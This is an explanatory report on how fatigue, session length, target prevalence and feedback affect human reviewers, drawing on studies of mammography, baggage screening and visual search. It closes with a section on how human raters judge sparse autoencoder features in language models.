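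The hit rates in the table are too high because Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the other reader had flagged it. They had no data on cancers that both readers missed, including those found through symptoms between screenings. Norwegian readers normally go through cases in the same order, so both may be strictest on the same women, and the cancers they both miss there are left out of the hit rates. The true decline could therefore be steeper than the table suggests.

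The decline could also look steeper than it was if readers read the most worrying cases first. They found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings among the first three cases of a batch, compared with 3.8 beyond position 66. In the 5,577 batches of a single case, they found 48 per 1,000. The researchers suspect that radiographers or first readers had told colleagues about worrying images, which those colleagues then read first. They therefore left positions 1 to 3 out of the model, but some of the same sorting may have affected later positions. The model's estimates of found and missed cancers add up to about 4.6 per 1,000 at position 10 and 4.1 at position 300. Either fewer women late in the batch had cancer, or both readers missed more of the cancers there. We can't tell which from the Norwegian records, because nobody had reversed the order of any batch.

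### Whether the two studies conflict

The English researchers concluded that they had found no significant decrement, and the Norwegian researchers reported a small decline. The numbers are closer than the conclusions. In the English study, the odds ratio for finding a cancer was 0.998 for every five additional cases, with a confidence interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. That looks like no change at all, but 200 cases contain 40 such steps:

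0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 0.92, with a range from 0.994⁴⁰ ≈ 0.79 to 1.0008⁴⁰ ≈ 1.03

Because detected cancers are rare, the ratio of odds is almost the same as the ratio of rates. The best English estimate is an 8% fall in cancers found over 200 cases, and the data are compatible with a change between a 21% fall and a 3% rise. In Norway, the number found fell by 10%, from 4.0 per 1,000 readings at position 10 to 3.6 at position 200, which is within the English range. The Norwegian study had more readings and could detect a change of this size, but the English study could neither confirm it nor rule it out.

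A rising threshold alone would also produce a fall of about this size. Suppose that an English reader starts with a hit rate of 0.80 and that 1% of the women have cancer. When the recall rate falls from 4.66% to 3.24%, the false-alarm rate falls from about 3.9% to about 2.5%. If d′ stays the same, the rise in c that produces this change lowers the hit rate to about 0.74, so the reader misses 7% of the cancers they would have found.

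Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest why the loss might be smaller. English readers may start with such a low threshold that most of the extra women they recall early on have minimal signs, and few have cancer. Dropping those recalls would then miss very few cancers. For this to be true, the evidence from cancers and healthy breasts would have to be distributed differently from the two equal bell curves that d′ and c assume, which is quite possible. Graded judgements could test this. In *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening*, Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues (2022) describe a Dutch trial in which 21 radiologists swiped across a tablet during their ordinary work to record how suspicious each case looked. They collected 42,215 scores, partly to learn whether performance changes within a session. In 2022 they were still waiting to learn which women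 had developed cancer.

In American data, much of the change happens within the first few examinations. *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading of Breast Cancer Screening* (Abbey, Bandos and colleagues, 2024) analysed 121,652 examinations by tomosynthesis, an X-ray technique that shows the breast in thin slices. The false-alarm rate fell from 15.5% for the first examination in a batch to 10.5% after three. After adjustment for differences such as the women's age and the time of day, the fall was less than half as large, from 11.5% to 9.4%. The hit rate did not change significantly (82.6% and 84.2%).

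Three examinations take about ten minutes, so tiredness is an unlikely cause. The researchers favour visual adaptation, in which the reader's eyes adjust to the general look of breast images and unusual areas stand out more. *Sequential reading effects in Dutch screening mammography*, an earlier analysis by Abbey, Webster and colleagues, found that suspicion scores and reading times both fell later in a batch. This supports adaptation, but lower suspicion fits a rising threshold just as well. Adaptation would improve discrimination, which the steady hit rate in the American data tentatively suggests, but 1,081 cancers spread over many positions are too few to be sure.

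### Test sets and forced pace

Before anyone had studied screening records on this scale, *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six experiments in which radiologists read prepared sets of images. Between 41% and 76% of the cases in these sets contained the abnormality, compared with about 1% in screening. The paper combined two of the experiments because their methods were so similar. The changes below are in percentage points over one session.

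| Images | Cases per session | Change in hit rate | Change in false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT scans at a fixed scrolling speed | 100 | −41 | −3, not significant |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | −8 | −5, not significant |
| Bone X-rays | 60 | −1, not significant | −27 |
| Mammograms | 50 | −7, not significant | −7, not significant |
| Mammograms | 27 | +15 | −8 |

The decline on the CT scans is far larger than any in the screening records. Readers had to find small lung nodules in scans of 20 sections each, which passed at a speed they could not control. They rated 10% of the scans containing a nodule as certainly clear in the first 25 cases, and 41% in the last 25. A reader whose attention drifts while the sections scroll past may never see the nodule. This session was also one of the two longest and had the most images per case, so the speed may not be the only reason for the decline.

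The short mammography sets showed no significant decline, and readers of the 27-case sets got better at both finding cancers and clearing healthy women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that performance may improve at the start of a session, level off and then deteriorate. The data fit this description, but they would also fit several others, because each part of the curve comes from a different experiment with different readers and images. Most of the experiments used only a few case orders, so harder cases may have come late by chance. The researchers chose these experiments because they had access to the raw data, and did not correct for multiple statistical tests. The 41-point fall is a good reason to be wary of a forced pace, but it would be unwise to expect a fall that large elsewhere.

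Airport studies suggest the same. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an experiment in which 22 baggage screeners at an international airport looked for simulated threats among ordinary bags and controlled the timing of the images. Their performance showed little sign of decline when the flow of bags was low or moderate, but it did decline when the flow was high. Letting screeners control the timing apparently offers limited protection when a queue is building up.

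Complex images may also require shorter sessions. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* (2024) reports on readers learning to interpret a shortened form of breast MRI.

As in Norway, larger batches in the FAST MRI study tended to have fewer false alarms and a lower hit rate. Overall agreement with the true outcomes tended to worsen in batches of more than 50 scans. Each scan has more images than a mammogram, so reading 50 scans takes longer and is more demanding than reading 50 mammograms.

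### Time of day and long shifts

Time of day and hours on shift need their own evidence, because they do not always change reviewers' verdicts in the same direction as time on task does.

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and Ana Lourenco compared recall rates across the day for more than 40,000 tomosynthesis examinations and 57,000 ordinary mammograms in Rhode Island. For tomosynthesis, the odds of recall rose by 7% with each hour, according to AuntMinnie's *Time of day may increase odds of DBT recalls*. The Radiological Society of North America's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* reports an increase of 11.5% an hour for radiologists with five years of experience or less, and no evidence of an increase for the others. At 11.5% an hour, the odds would more than double over eight hours.

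Inexperienced readers recalled more women as the day went on, whereas readers in the batch studies recalled fewer as the session went on. A tired reader who is unsure may prefer to order another test, while a reader becomes more selective further into a batch. Both could happen to the same person on the same day. AuntMinnie's *Could DBT help with caseload-related fatigue during pandemic?* describes a later study of nearly 150,000 examinations, in which Baird's team found that the time-of-day effect declined during the COVID-19 pandemic, when readers had fewer cases. That suggests that workload contributes to the effect, although much else changed in those months. In Norway, Backmann and colleagues had earlier found that hit rates and false-alarm rates both fell over the day, so even the direction of the effect differs between programmes.

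The evidence linking very long shifts to errors is more consistent, though the effects are small in absolute terms. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a comparison of the preliminary and final readings of 8,062 images by ten trainees who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies, meaning differences that could affect the patient, occurred in 2% of readings from the last two hours and 1% of earlier ones. The review also covers Hanna and colleagues' analysis of 2.9 million examinations, in which major discrepancies were more common with longer shifts and higher volumes. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) cites research in which radiologists' errors peaked between 10 and 12 hours into a shift. For MRI scans and CT scans of blood vessels, it gives major discrepancy rates of 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight.

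Sleep loss and time on task also affect reading speed differently. Hanna and colleagues had radiologists look for fractures in 20 bone X-rays after a nine-hour day shift and after a nine-hour night shift. Aquino and colleagues report that after the night shift, the radiologists performed worse, took 36 seconds per case instead of 25, and needed almost four seconds more before their eyes first settled on a fracture. In the batch studies, by contrast, readers sped up as they went on. Slowing down late in a shift may therefore be a sign that a reviewer is tired, while speeding up during a session may mean the reviewer is skimming or has warmed up.

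Other studies found no harm from night work or late hours. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (2023) reports no significant difference in errors between morning, evening and night shifts in a sample of 1,006 X-rays. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) counted how often senior radiologists at a Shanghai hospital corrected junior radiologists' reports. The seniors corrected 28.9% of reports from the first part of day shifts and 22.2% from the rest. For night shifts, the figures were 22.9% and 19.0%.

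The Shanghai figures are hard to interpret because the seniors were on shift too. Corrections could have dropped because the juniors made fewer mistakes or because the tired seniors missed more of them. The same ambiguity arises whenever one person's verdicts serve as the reference standard for another's. The workload also changed, from about 30 reports an hour in the first half of the night to about 10 in the second.

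### What a break changes

Readers in the English data raised more false alarms after longer breaks, whereas they would have done better if they had simply tired and recovered with rest. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that after at least eight hours away, readers recalled about 5% of women at first and 3.5% by the 200th case. When the researchers counted every gap of 20 minutes or more as a break, the figures were 4.7% and 3.2%. The false-alarm rate over the first 30 cases was 4.7% after the long breaks and 4.3% under the 20-minute definition. A short break seems to undo part of the rise in readers' threshold for recall, and a night away more of it.

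A lower threshold should also help readers find more cancers, but cancers are so rare that the English study could easily have missed the increase. The extra false alarms after a break are therefore a known drawback, while the benefit is plausible but nobody has measured it in screening. Break length is also partly confounded with time of day, because an eight-hour gap nearly always ends in the morning.

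Unlike breaks, interruptions come at times the reader doesn't choose. In *Impact of Interruptions During Screening Mammography on Physician Well-Being and Patient Care* (Yoon, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2024), nine radiologists read 150 mammograms, 25 of them with subtle cancers, both with and without interruptions. With interruptions, they recalled 35.4% of the women, compared with 31.4% without, and their accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 73.6%. They also reported more physical fatigue and mental effort.

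If accuracy means the share of all verdicts that were correct, those two pairs of figures give approximate hit and false-alarm rates. The hit rate is about 65% in both conditions, while the false-alarm rate rises from about 25% to 30% with interruptions. Interruptions thus seem to have reduced the readers' ability to discriminate, because they wrongly flagged more healthy women without finding more cancers. The size of the effect is uncertain, since there were only nine readers and the results barely met the usual threshold for statistical significance.

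Most of the evidence that breaks help comes from laboratory experiments. Both imposed and self-chosen breaks reduced the decline in performance in several of these, but not in all. The closest workplace comparison is again from baggage screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study in which one group of screeners worked for the usual 20 minutes and another could work for up to 60 minutes but stop whenever they wished. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats, so the 20-minute limit had no visible benefit for detection. Screeners also said they felt more engaged when they could choose when to stop.

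### Setting the length of a session

Backmann and colleagues suggest batches of about 60 to 70 mammograms, while Taylor-Phillips and colleagues would let readers continue through as many as 200 if they wish, with few interruptions and breaks when they choose. The range of 60 to 70 has little direct support. Backmann and colleagues based it partly on a study of 13 radiologists who began to blink more after 20 tomosynthesis examinations, or about 23 minutes, and then calculated how many mammograms a reader gets through in that time. Their own model assumes that performance changes smoothly with a mammogram's position in the batch, so it could not have revealed a sudden drop, and the unadjusted hit rates don't show one either.

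A better way to choose is to compare the harm done by misses and by false alarms. Between positions 10 and 200 in Norway, false alarms fell by 15 per 1,000 readings and cancers found fell by 0.4, so readers avoided nearly 40 false alarms for each cancer they no longer reported. The trade-off would be more favourable if there were fewer cancers to find at later positions, which may explain some of the drop. A screening programme might accept this trade-off, especially as a second reader will catch many of the cancers the first one misses. Someone who is the only check on a dangerous action probably should not accept it, and would do better with shorter sessions and a low threshold for raising an alarm, even though this would produce more false alarms.

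Rest may not be the best remedy for the decline within a session, since readers in these studies could apparently still tell cancers from healthy tissue about as well late in the session as early on. None of the screening studies tested whether a reminder of what to report would work as well as a break. Rest is more clearly justified near the end of a ten-hour shift or after a night without sleep, when people are both slower and less accurate.

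Pace matters at least as much as length. The decline was steepest where readers could not stop the images, and mildest where they could look as long as they liked and leave when they wanted. No study randomly assigned radiologists to these conditions, so the comparison also reflects differences in the images, the readers and the stakes. Even so, raters and approvers who set their own pace have a protection that the CT readers lacked.

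The mammography results may apply only partly to such work. English readers must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and regularly compare their results with those of their peers. An annotator who is new to a task and is paid per item has less practice and more reason to rush, so the English results alone don't justify two-hour sessions. It would be more sensible to start with sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, about the length of an English batch, and extend them only if the hit rate doesn't fall.

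The order of the items deserves as much care as their number. Reviewers report targets more readily in the first few minutes after a break, so a team that always puts the same items first will find more apparent targets in them, whatever they contain. Giving half the reviewers the items in reverse order prevents this and, as in CO-OPS, lets the team distinguish changes in the reviewers from differences between the items. It takes almost no extra effort, although some of the English readers complained about having to reverse their paperwork too.

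## Setting how often targets appear and what feedback reviewers get

Whoever plans a session decides, often without noticing, how many of its items will be targets and whether reviewers learn if they were right. Both choices can change a reviewer's threshold for reporting a target, even when the reviewer is fully rested.

### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images and varied the share of images that contained a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images had one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists later studies that found it with letters, road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms, including one with medical professionals in a clinic.

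Some of these extra misses are what we should expect from a person who simply wants to be right as often as possible. That person should report an item only when it is more likely than not to be a target. If p is the prevalence, and the evidence follows the two equal bell curves of signal detection theory, the best threshold is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The fraction (1 − p)/p gives the odds against an item being a target before anyone looks at it, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12, the threshold c that maximizes accuracy is 0 at 50% prevalence, 0.65 at 20% and 2.17 at 1%. With a threshold of 2.17, the reviewer would miss about 87% of the targets and still be right on 99% of items. Reviewers whose misses have serious consequences should therefore not aim for the highest accuracy, which is what they would do if they followed instructions to "be as accurate as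 possible".

### The two-threshold model

A person searches a complicated image piece by piece. In 2010, Wolfe and M. J. Van Wert proposed that two thresholds govern this search. The person reports an object as the target if the evidence for it exceeds an identification threshold, and otherwise moves on to another object. A quitting threshold determines how long they search before answering "absent".

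When targets become rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. Demanding more evidence reduces false alarms, but it also makes people dismiss some targets they have looked at. Because they stop sooner, they answer "absent" faster and never look at some targets. In an eye-tracking study by Chad Peltier and Mark Becker at 10% prevalence, people had never looked directly at 76% of the targets they missed.

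Giving up early can't be the whole explanation, however. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which one group watched 24 letters drift continuously across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key when they saw the target. They never answered "absent", so there was no search to cut short. A second group searched ordinary still displays. Across both groups, people found 48.4% of targets when targets appeared in 40% of the six-second periods and 43.5% when they appeared in 10%. The drop was about as large for moving displays as for still ones.

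In a second experiment, people looked for two letters at once, one common and one rare. A target was present half the time, but they still found fewer of the rare letters (36.8%, compared with 41.4%). Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity also affects which objects attract a closer look. If so, telling reviewers to search for longer may not help much, because they could spend the extra time looking at the wrong things.

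### Why the effect can look like fatigue

A training set full of targets encourages reviewers to expect too many. As in Craig's account of the vigilance studies, reviewers with that expectation become stricter about reporting targets as they learn how rare targets are. They report fewer targets and reach verdicts faster. Both changes also appeared within mammography sessions, so a supervisor could easily mistake them for tiredness.

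Timing may help distinguish fatigue from adjustment to how often targets appear. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which prevalence changed gradually over 1,000 trials. People's thresholds followed it with a delay, as if they were relying on the last two or three dozen trials. An adjustment that quick should be mostly over within the first hundred items, whereas fatigue should keep building. This adjustment also explains a newcomer's behaviour better than that of an experienced mammogram reader, who already knows that cancers are rare.

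Rare targets can also make the work dull, which leads to lapses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people complete 1,420 searches for a letter T. The T was present in either 10% or 50% of searches, and people received no feedback. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when targets were rare, and also when their minds had wandered. In most of the researchers' comparisons, adding prevalence to a statistical model that already included mind wandering improved the model little.

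The researchers do not rule out a direct effect of prevalence, partly because the best models were only slightly better than the others. They also measured mind wandering without manipulating it, so something else could have caused both the wandering and the misses. Response times may help separate the explanations, since people took slightly longer to answer "absent" when their minds had wandered, whereas giving up early makes those answers faster.

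### When the category widens instead

In 2018, David Levari and colleagues reported the opposite effect. They showed people dots ranging from blue to purple, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end. As blue dots became rarer, people who received no feedback started to call more of the in-between dots blue. Similarly, when clearly threatening faces or clearly unethical research proposals became rare, people began to include milder ones. Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change. People's threshold for identifying a target falls, so they miss fewer targets but raise more false alarms.

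Feedback helps explain why rare targets can lead some reviewers to report less and others to report more. Suppose a reviewer has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. If 50 of 100 items are targets, the reviewer misses ten targets and raises five false alarms. If only 20 are targets, the reviewer misses four and raises eight false alarms. A reviewer who is told about every error will notice that most are now false alarms and respond by reporting less.

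Without feedback, reviewers know only how often they have answered "yes" and "no". Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) point out in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* that a long run of "no" answers can mean either that targets are rare or that the reviewer is being too strict. A reviewer who is confident about what a target looks like will conclude that targets are rare, but one who is unsure, for example about where blue ends and purple begins, may decide they have been too strict and loosen the definition.

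This widening has appeared less reliably in later work than the low-prevalence effect has. In three studies, people judged whether two photographs showed the same face and received no feedback. One study found a lower threshold, one found a small change in that direction, and one found no significant change.

The widening matters to anyone who uses annotations to track a model's progress. Suppose the share of harmful answers falls from 50% to 10%. If an annotator keeps a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the share of answers marked harmful falls from 45% to 17%. But if the annotator's threshold, c, drops from 0.22 to −0.20 over the same period, the share marked harmful falls only to about 27%. The annotations would then show a drop of less than half, when harmful answers had actually fallen by four-fifths.

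### How much feedback matters

The largest summary of the evidence is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 effects from 29 publications. Each effect compares search at low prevalence (1% to 30%) with search at medium prevalence (40% to 60%). The researchers report each difference as Hedges' g, which is the medium-prevalence value minus the low-prevalence value, in standard deviations. A negative g therefore means the value was higher when targets were rare.

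| Comparison | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, medium minus low prevalence | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 |
| Discrimination (d′), medium minus low prevalence | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Extra threshold difference with feedback after every trial, compared with none | −0.97 | −1.86 to −0.08 |
| Extra threshold difference with feedback after each block, compared with none | 0.14 | −0.27 to 0.55 |

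Making targets rarer made people much less willing to report them, but did not clearly change how well they could tell targets from non-targets. This effect grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference between the two prevalences. Feedback after every trial made people even less willing to report targets. Feedback after a block of trials made no clear difference, but this result is tentative because all six estimates came from one publication.

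The average shift is probably somewhat overestimated. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished, though Caruso and colleagues think differences in design are the more likely reason. Their analysis also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 effects that qualified. Few studies tested prevalence below 1%, so the size of the shift at rates common in screening remains uncertain.

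Lyu and colleagues tested whether expertise protects people. They showed 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists, images of white blood cells for two seconds each and asked them to spot blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. Everyone did the task twice, once with feedback after every image and once without. Each time, half of the first 120 images showed blast cells, but only 20% of the next 240 did. Nobody was told how common blast cells would be. The thresholds below follow from the paper's regression.

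| Group | Feedback | c at 50% prevalence | c at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Every image | −0.04 | 0.55 |
| Novices | None | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Experts | Every image | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Experts | None | 0.48 | 0.43 |

With feedback, both novices and experts became stricter about calling a cell a blast as blast cells became rarer, but the experts' threshold shifted less than half as much. These thresholds and the d′ values from the same regression imply that the hit rate fell from roughly 64% to 40% for novices and from 78% to 70% for experts. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly.

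The high thresholds in the condition without feedback partly carried over from earlier trials. People who did the feedback condition first ended it with a strict threshold and kept that threshold in the next condition, even though blast cells were common again. Among people who started without feedback, novices had a threshold close to zero, while experts were already strict, perhaps because they were used to seeing few blast cells at work.

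### What to expect from annotators

Annotators rarely learn whether each verdict was right. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff checking for fake identity cards, explains that a human screener would not be needed if somebody already knew the right answer. So the low-prevalence experiments that gave feedback after every trial are a poor guide to ordinary annotation.

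Wolfe's 2022 experiment comes closer, because its 803 participants were using a commercial app for labelling medical images and competing for cash prizes. They judged whether skin lesions were cancerous, in sets of 80 in which either 20% or 50% were. When participants got feedback, they were stricter about calling a lesion cancerous if cancers were rarer. Without feedback, their average threshold was 0.34 at 50% prevalence and 0.31 at 20%, a difference that could be due to chance.

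Annotators who get no feedback can still miss more targets when targets are rare. Dewis's participants received no feedback and still missed more of the rare letters, as did those who watched the drifting letters. Reviewers can also learn from other sources that targets are rare. Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues gave no feedback but told people the prevalence before each set of blood cells, and both novices and experts became less willing to report a target when prevalence was low.

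| What reviewers know | What they look for | Usual result when targets become rare |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each verdict was right | Letters, weapons, cells, lesions | Higher threshold, more misses |
| That targets are rare, but not which verdicts were right | Abnormal cells | Higher threshold, more misses |
| Neither | A definite object in a cluttered display | More misses in several studies, but not with road hazards |
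| Neither | Cells or lesions that can be hard to classify | Little change |
| Neither | Examples of a vague category | Lower threshold, more false alarms |

Annotation can resemble any of the last three rows. Finding one false statement in a long answer is a search for a definite object, and an annotator may stop reading too soon. Deciding whether an answer is "unhelpful" is more like deciding whether a dot is blue. Many tasks combine both, so a team can't tell in advance whether misses will rise as targets get rarer. It has to measure the direction of drift, for example with known-answer items.

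### Planting extra targets

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, and most have failed. Making people wait before they answer didn't eliminate it, nor did showing the display in two halves or marking the areas a person had not yet looked at. Having two people search the same image has given mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that only one of the seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 raised the hit rate. That method used short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also raised false alarms.

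The bursts probably work by teaching people to expect targets. In Wolfe's labelling experiment, a set with 50% prevalence and feedback lowered people's thresholds for calling something a target on the next set, while a set with 20% prevalence and feedback raised them. The change lasted through all 80 images and did not fade measurably when the next set came hours or days later. A set without feedback had almost no effect on the next one.

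In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) compared bursts to scattered probes, which are single planted targets followed by feedback. Their 102 participants searched 250 letter displays, 10% of which contained a target. They also completed 50 extra trials, either grouped in the middle as a burst or spread throughout. Both arrangements raised the hit rate on the real trials, with no significant difference between them.

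Further experiments mixed 50 probes into 150 real trials, and people searched for either a T or an O. The hit rate for real targets rose from 68.7% to 74.4% in one experiment with 81 people, and from 68.0% to 75.6% in another with 32. The false-alarm rate stayed the same, but it was already so low (below 2% in the larger experiment) that it had almost no room to change. Probes may therefore cause more false alarms in work where targets and non-targets are easier to confuse.

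Eye tracking showed that the probes helped people look in better places rather than search much more thoroughly. The share of targets that people missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, and people looked first at letters that resembled the more frequently planted target. They looked at about the same number of letters before answering "absent" (16.8 with probes and 16.5 without).

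The method's main weakness is that planting one kind of target may not help people find another. When every probe contained one of the two letters, people found no more of the other letter than before. Similarly, planted arithmetic mistakes might not help an annotator notice invented citations much. In the experiment with 81 people, probes improved detection of the frequently planted letter even without feedback, but improved detection of the rarer letter only with feedback.

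Probes also take time. Those experiments used one probe for every three real trials, which doubled the share of trials with a target from 20% to 40%. If 10 of 1,000 real items are targets, a team would need to plant 100 more to raise the prevalence to 10%. That time may have better uses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a simulated screening study, found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

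Airports already plant targets on a large scale. Their X-ray machines insert images of weapons into the scans of passengers' bags and tell screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not. Screeners also found their work more engaging, so the benefit may come partly from better attention as well as from changed expectations.

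### Altered feedback and motivation

Another approach is to make reviewers believe they are missing too much. Kunar and colleagues had students with no medical training search 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained an added cancer. After each block, the researchers used invented figures to tell students in one group that they were missing around 40% of cancers, while most people missed 20%. These students missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, because their threshold for reporting a cancer fell while d′ stayed about the same. Telling students that they were doing better than average had no clear effect.

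In a second experiment, people received false reports that they were making too many errors of both kinds. False alarms rose again, but this time misses did not fall significantly. The deception would also be hard to keep up with professional reviewers, who could compare the reports with their own records and would then have good reason to distrust any feedback.

Honest appeals did better in some tasks. People who signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer targets in a letter search, but the pledge made no difference with mammograms. In a final mammogram experiment, one group read about the harm that wrong diagnoses cause and how the research might save lives, while another read neutral facts about screening. The first group missed fewer cancers, with no measurable increase in false alarms. But its threshold for reporting cancer was lower, so false alarms may have increased by too little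 to detect with 20 people in each group.

| Remedy | Misses | False alarms | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts of common targets with feedback | Fewer | More with baggage images, no clear change with letters | Takes time from real items |
| Scattered probes | 6 to 8 percentage points fewer | No clear change, but very rare to begin with | Little or no help with unlike targets |
| False reports of too many misses | Fewer, by 1.6 standard deviations | More, by 1.3 | Deceives reviewers |
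| False reports of both kinds of error | No clear change | More, by 1.0 | Deceives reviewers |
| Signed pledge | Fewer with letters, by 0.8, no clear change with mammograms | No clear change | May not help in work that already seems important |
| Explaining why the task matters | Fewer, by 0.9 | No clear change | Small study of untrained students |

Explaining why misses matter takes almost no effort, so it is a sensible place to start. Probes are worth trying if a team knows what its targets look like and has room for the extra items. Even where feedback after every real item is possible, it could make matters worse when targets are rare, because most of it will confirm that "no" was right. A score after each block seems less risky. It had no clear effect on thresholds in the meta-analysis, and it slowed the decline in performance in two of the three vigilance experiments by Robison and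 colleagues.

### Test sets with many targets

Teams often qualify reviewers on a set in which about half the items are targets, so that a short test includes plenty of them. But targets can be far rarer in practice. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. If reviewers respond to prevalence as people did in Wolfe's baggage task, a group that misses 7% of targets on the test could miss 30% at work.

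How often targets appear also affects how useful a reviewer's reports are, even if the reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. With a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, 89% of reports are correct when half the items are targets, but only about 7% are correct when 1% of the items are targets.

Such a test can show whether a reviewer is able to tell targets from non-targets, but not how readily the same person will report them at work. Discrimination is safer to measure this way because the meta-analysis found no reliable difference in d′ between low and medium prevalence. It is also better to withhold feedback during the test, unless the team wants to lower the reviewer's threshold, because Wolfe's results suggest that feedback on a set full of targets could still affect verdicts days later.

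Testing at the real prevalence would avoid the problem but takes far more work. At 1% prevalence, a reviewer would have to inspect 5,000 items to see 50 targets, and a measured hit rate of 80% would still have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

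## Designing human checks of model features

People who check features are looking for extremely rare targets. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 0.01% of passages activate a given feature. A rater who read 1,000 random passages would most likely never see it active. Researchers therefore choose which passages raters see, and that choice can change the verdict as much as a rater's fatigue can.

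### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder takes the model's activations at one position in a text, x, and converts them into a much longer list of feature activations, f₁, f₂ and so on, almost all of them zero. The decoder stores one direction, d, for each feature and rebuilds the original list by adding up the active ones:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the original list as closely as possible while keeping most feature activations at zero. For the second goal, Anthropic researchers used a penalty that grows with the total size of the activations (Transformer Circuits Thread). A newer design keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, trained autoencoders with about 32,000 features, of which only 32 could be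 active at once.

This procedure does not reward features for being understandable to people. Many are understandable anyway, but a person has to look at examples to find out which.

### What raters see and what they answer

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted features from a tiny one-layer language model. A blinded rater scored the features much higher than the model's individual neurons. In 2024, several teams used similar ratings to compare different kinds of autoencoder.

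The teams chose examples differently. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters decided whether a feature had an explanation, paying particular attention to the passages that activated it most. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the researchers looked at the 20 strongest examples, a random selection of weaker ones, and the words the feature made the model more likely to produce. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), raters saw examples from the whole range of activation. Some features respond to one idea when strongly active and to a mixture of things when weakly active. Such a feature could easily pass a check that emphasises strong examples and fail one that covers the whole range.

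Most of these raters chose between "yes", "maybe" and "no", but crowdworkers for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) rated interpretability from 0 to 100. They gave random neurons an average of 32.6 and random features 52.8. Features that the researchers had identified as part of a particular behaviour averaged 62.3 for one behaviour and 81.5 for another.

Both formats leave raters to decide how clear a feature's meaning must be to count as interpretable. The two raters of attention-layer features set a high bar, but still thought they might have seen a single meaning in features that had several, and missed features too abstract to recognise from the examples. Raters for different papers probably set different thresholds, so it is risky to compare the share of "interpretable" features across papers.

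Teams have often had only one rater per feature. *Improving Dictionary Learning* divided 150 features from one model among five raters, 30 each. These ratings are enough to compare the averages of two kinds of autoencoder, but not to tell whether a particular low rating reflects the feature or the rater. For *Jumping Ahead*, five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 autoencoders, and the three autoencoder designs received similar ratings.

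When raters judge the same features, researchers can measure how much the raters disagree. For *From Input to Output*, two researchers checked 40 features on a five-point scale, and the paper compares each person's ratings with the automated score separately. For *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two language models rated the same 100 features of an image model by one rubric. The researchers also measured how similar the raters' written descriptions were, which is useful because two people can both find a feature clear but disagree about what it means.

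### Checking an explanation against all levels of activation

If raters see only the examples that activate a feature most strongly, a wrong explanation can look right. Suppose a neuron in an image classifier responds only to dachshunds. The images that activate it most strongly all show dogs, so a rater would agree that "dog" describes them, although the neuron does not respond to most dogs.

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a crowdsourcing method that can catch this mistake. The method measures the correlation, across a whole set of images, between a neuron's activity and whether each image shows what the explanation names. An explanation that predicted the neuron's activity perfectly would score 1, and a useless one about 0.

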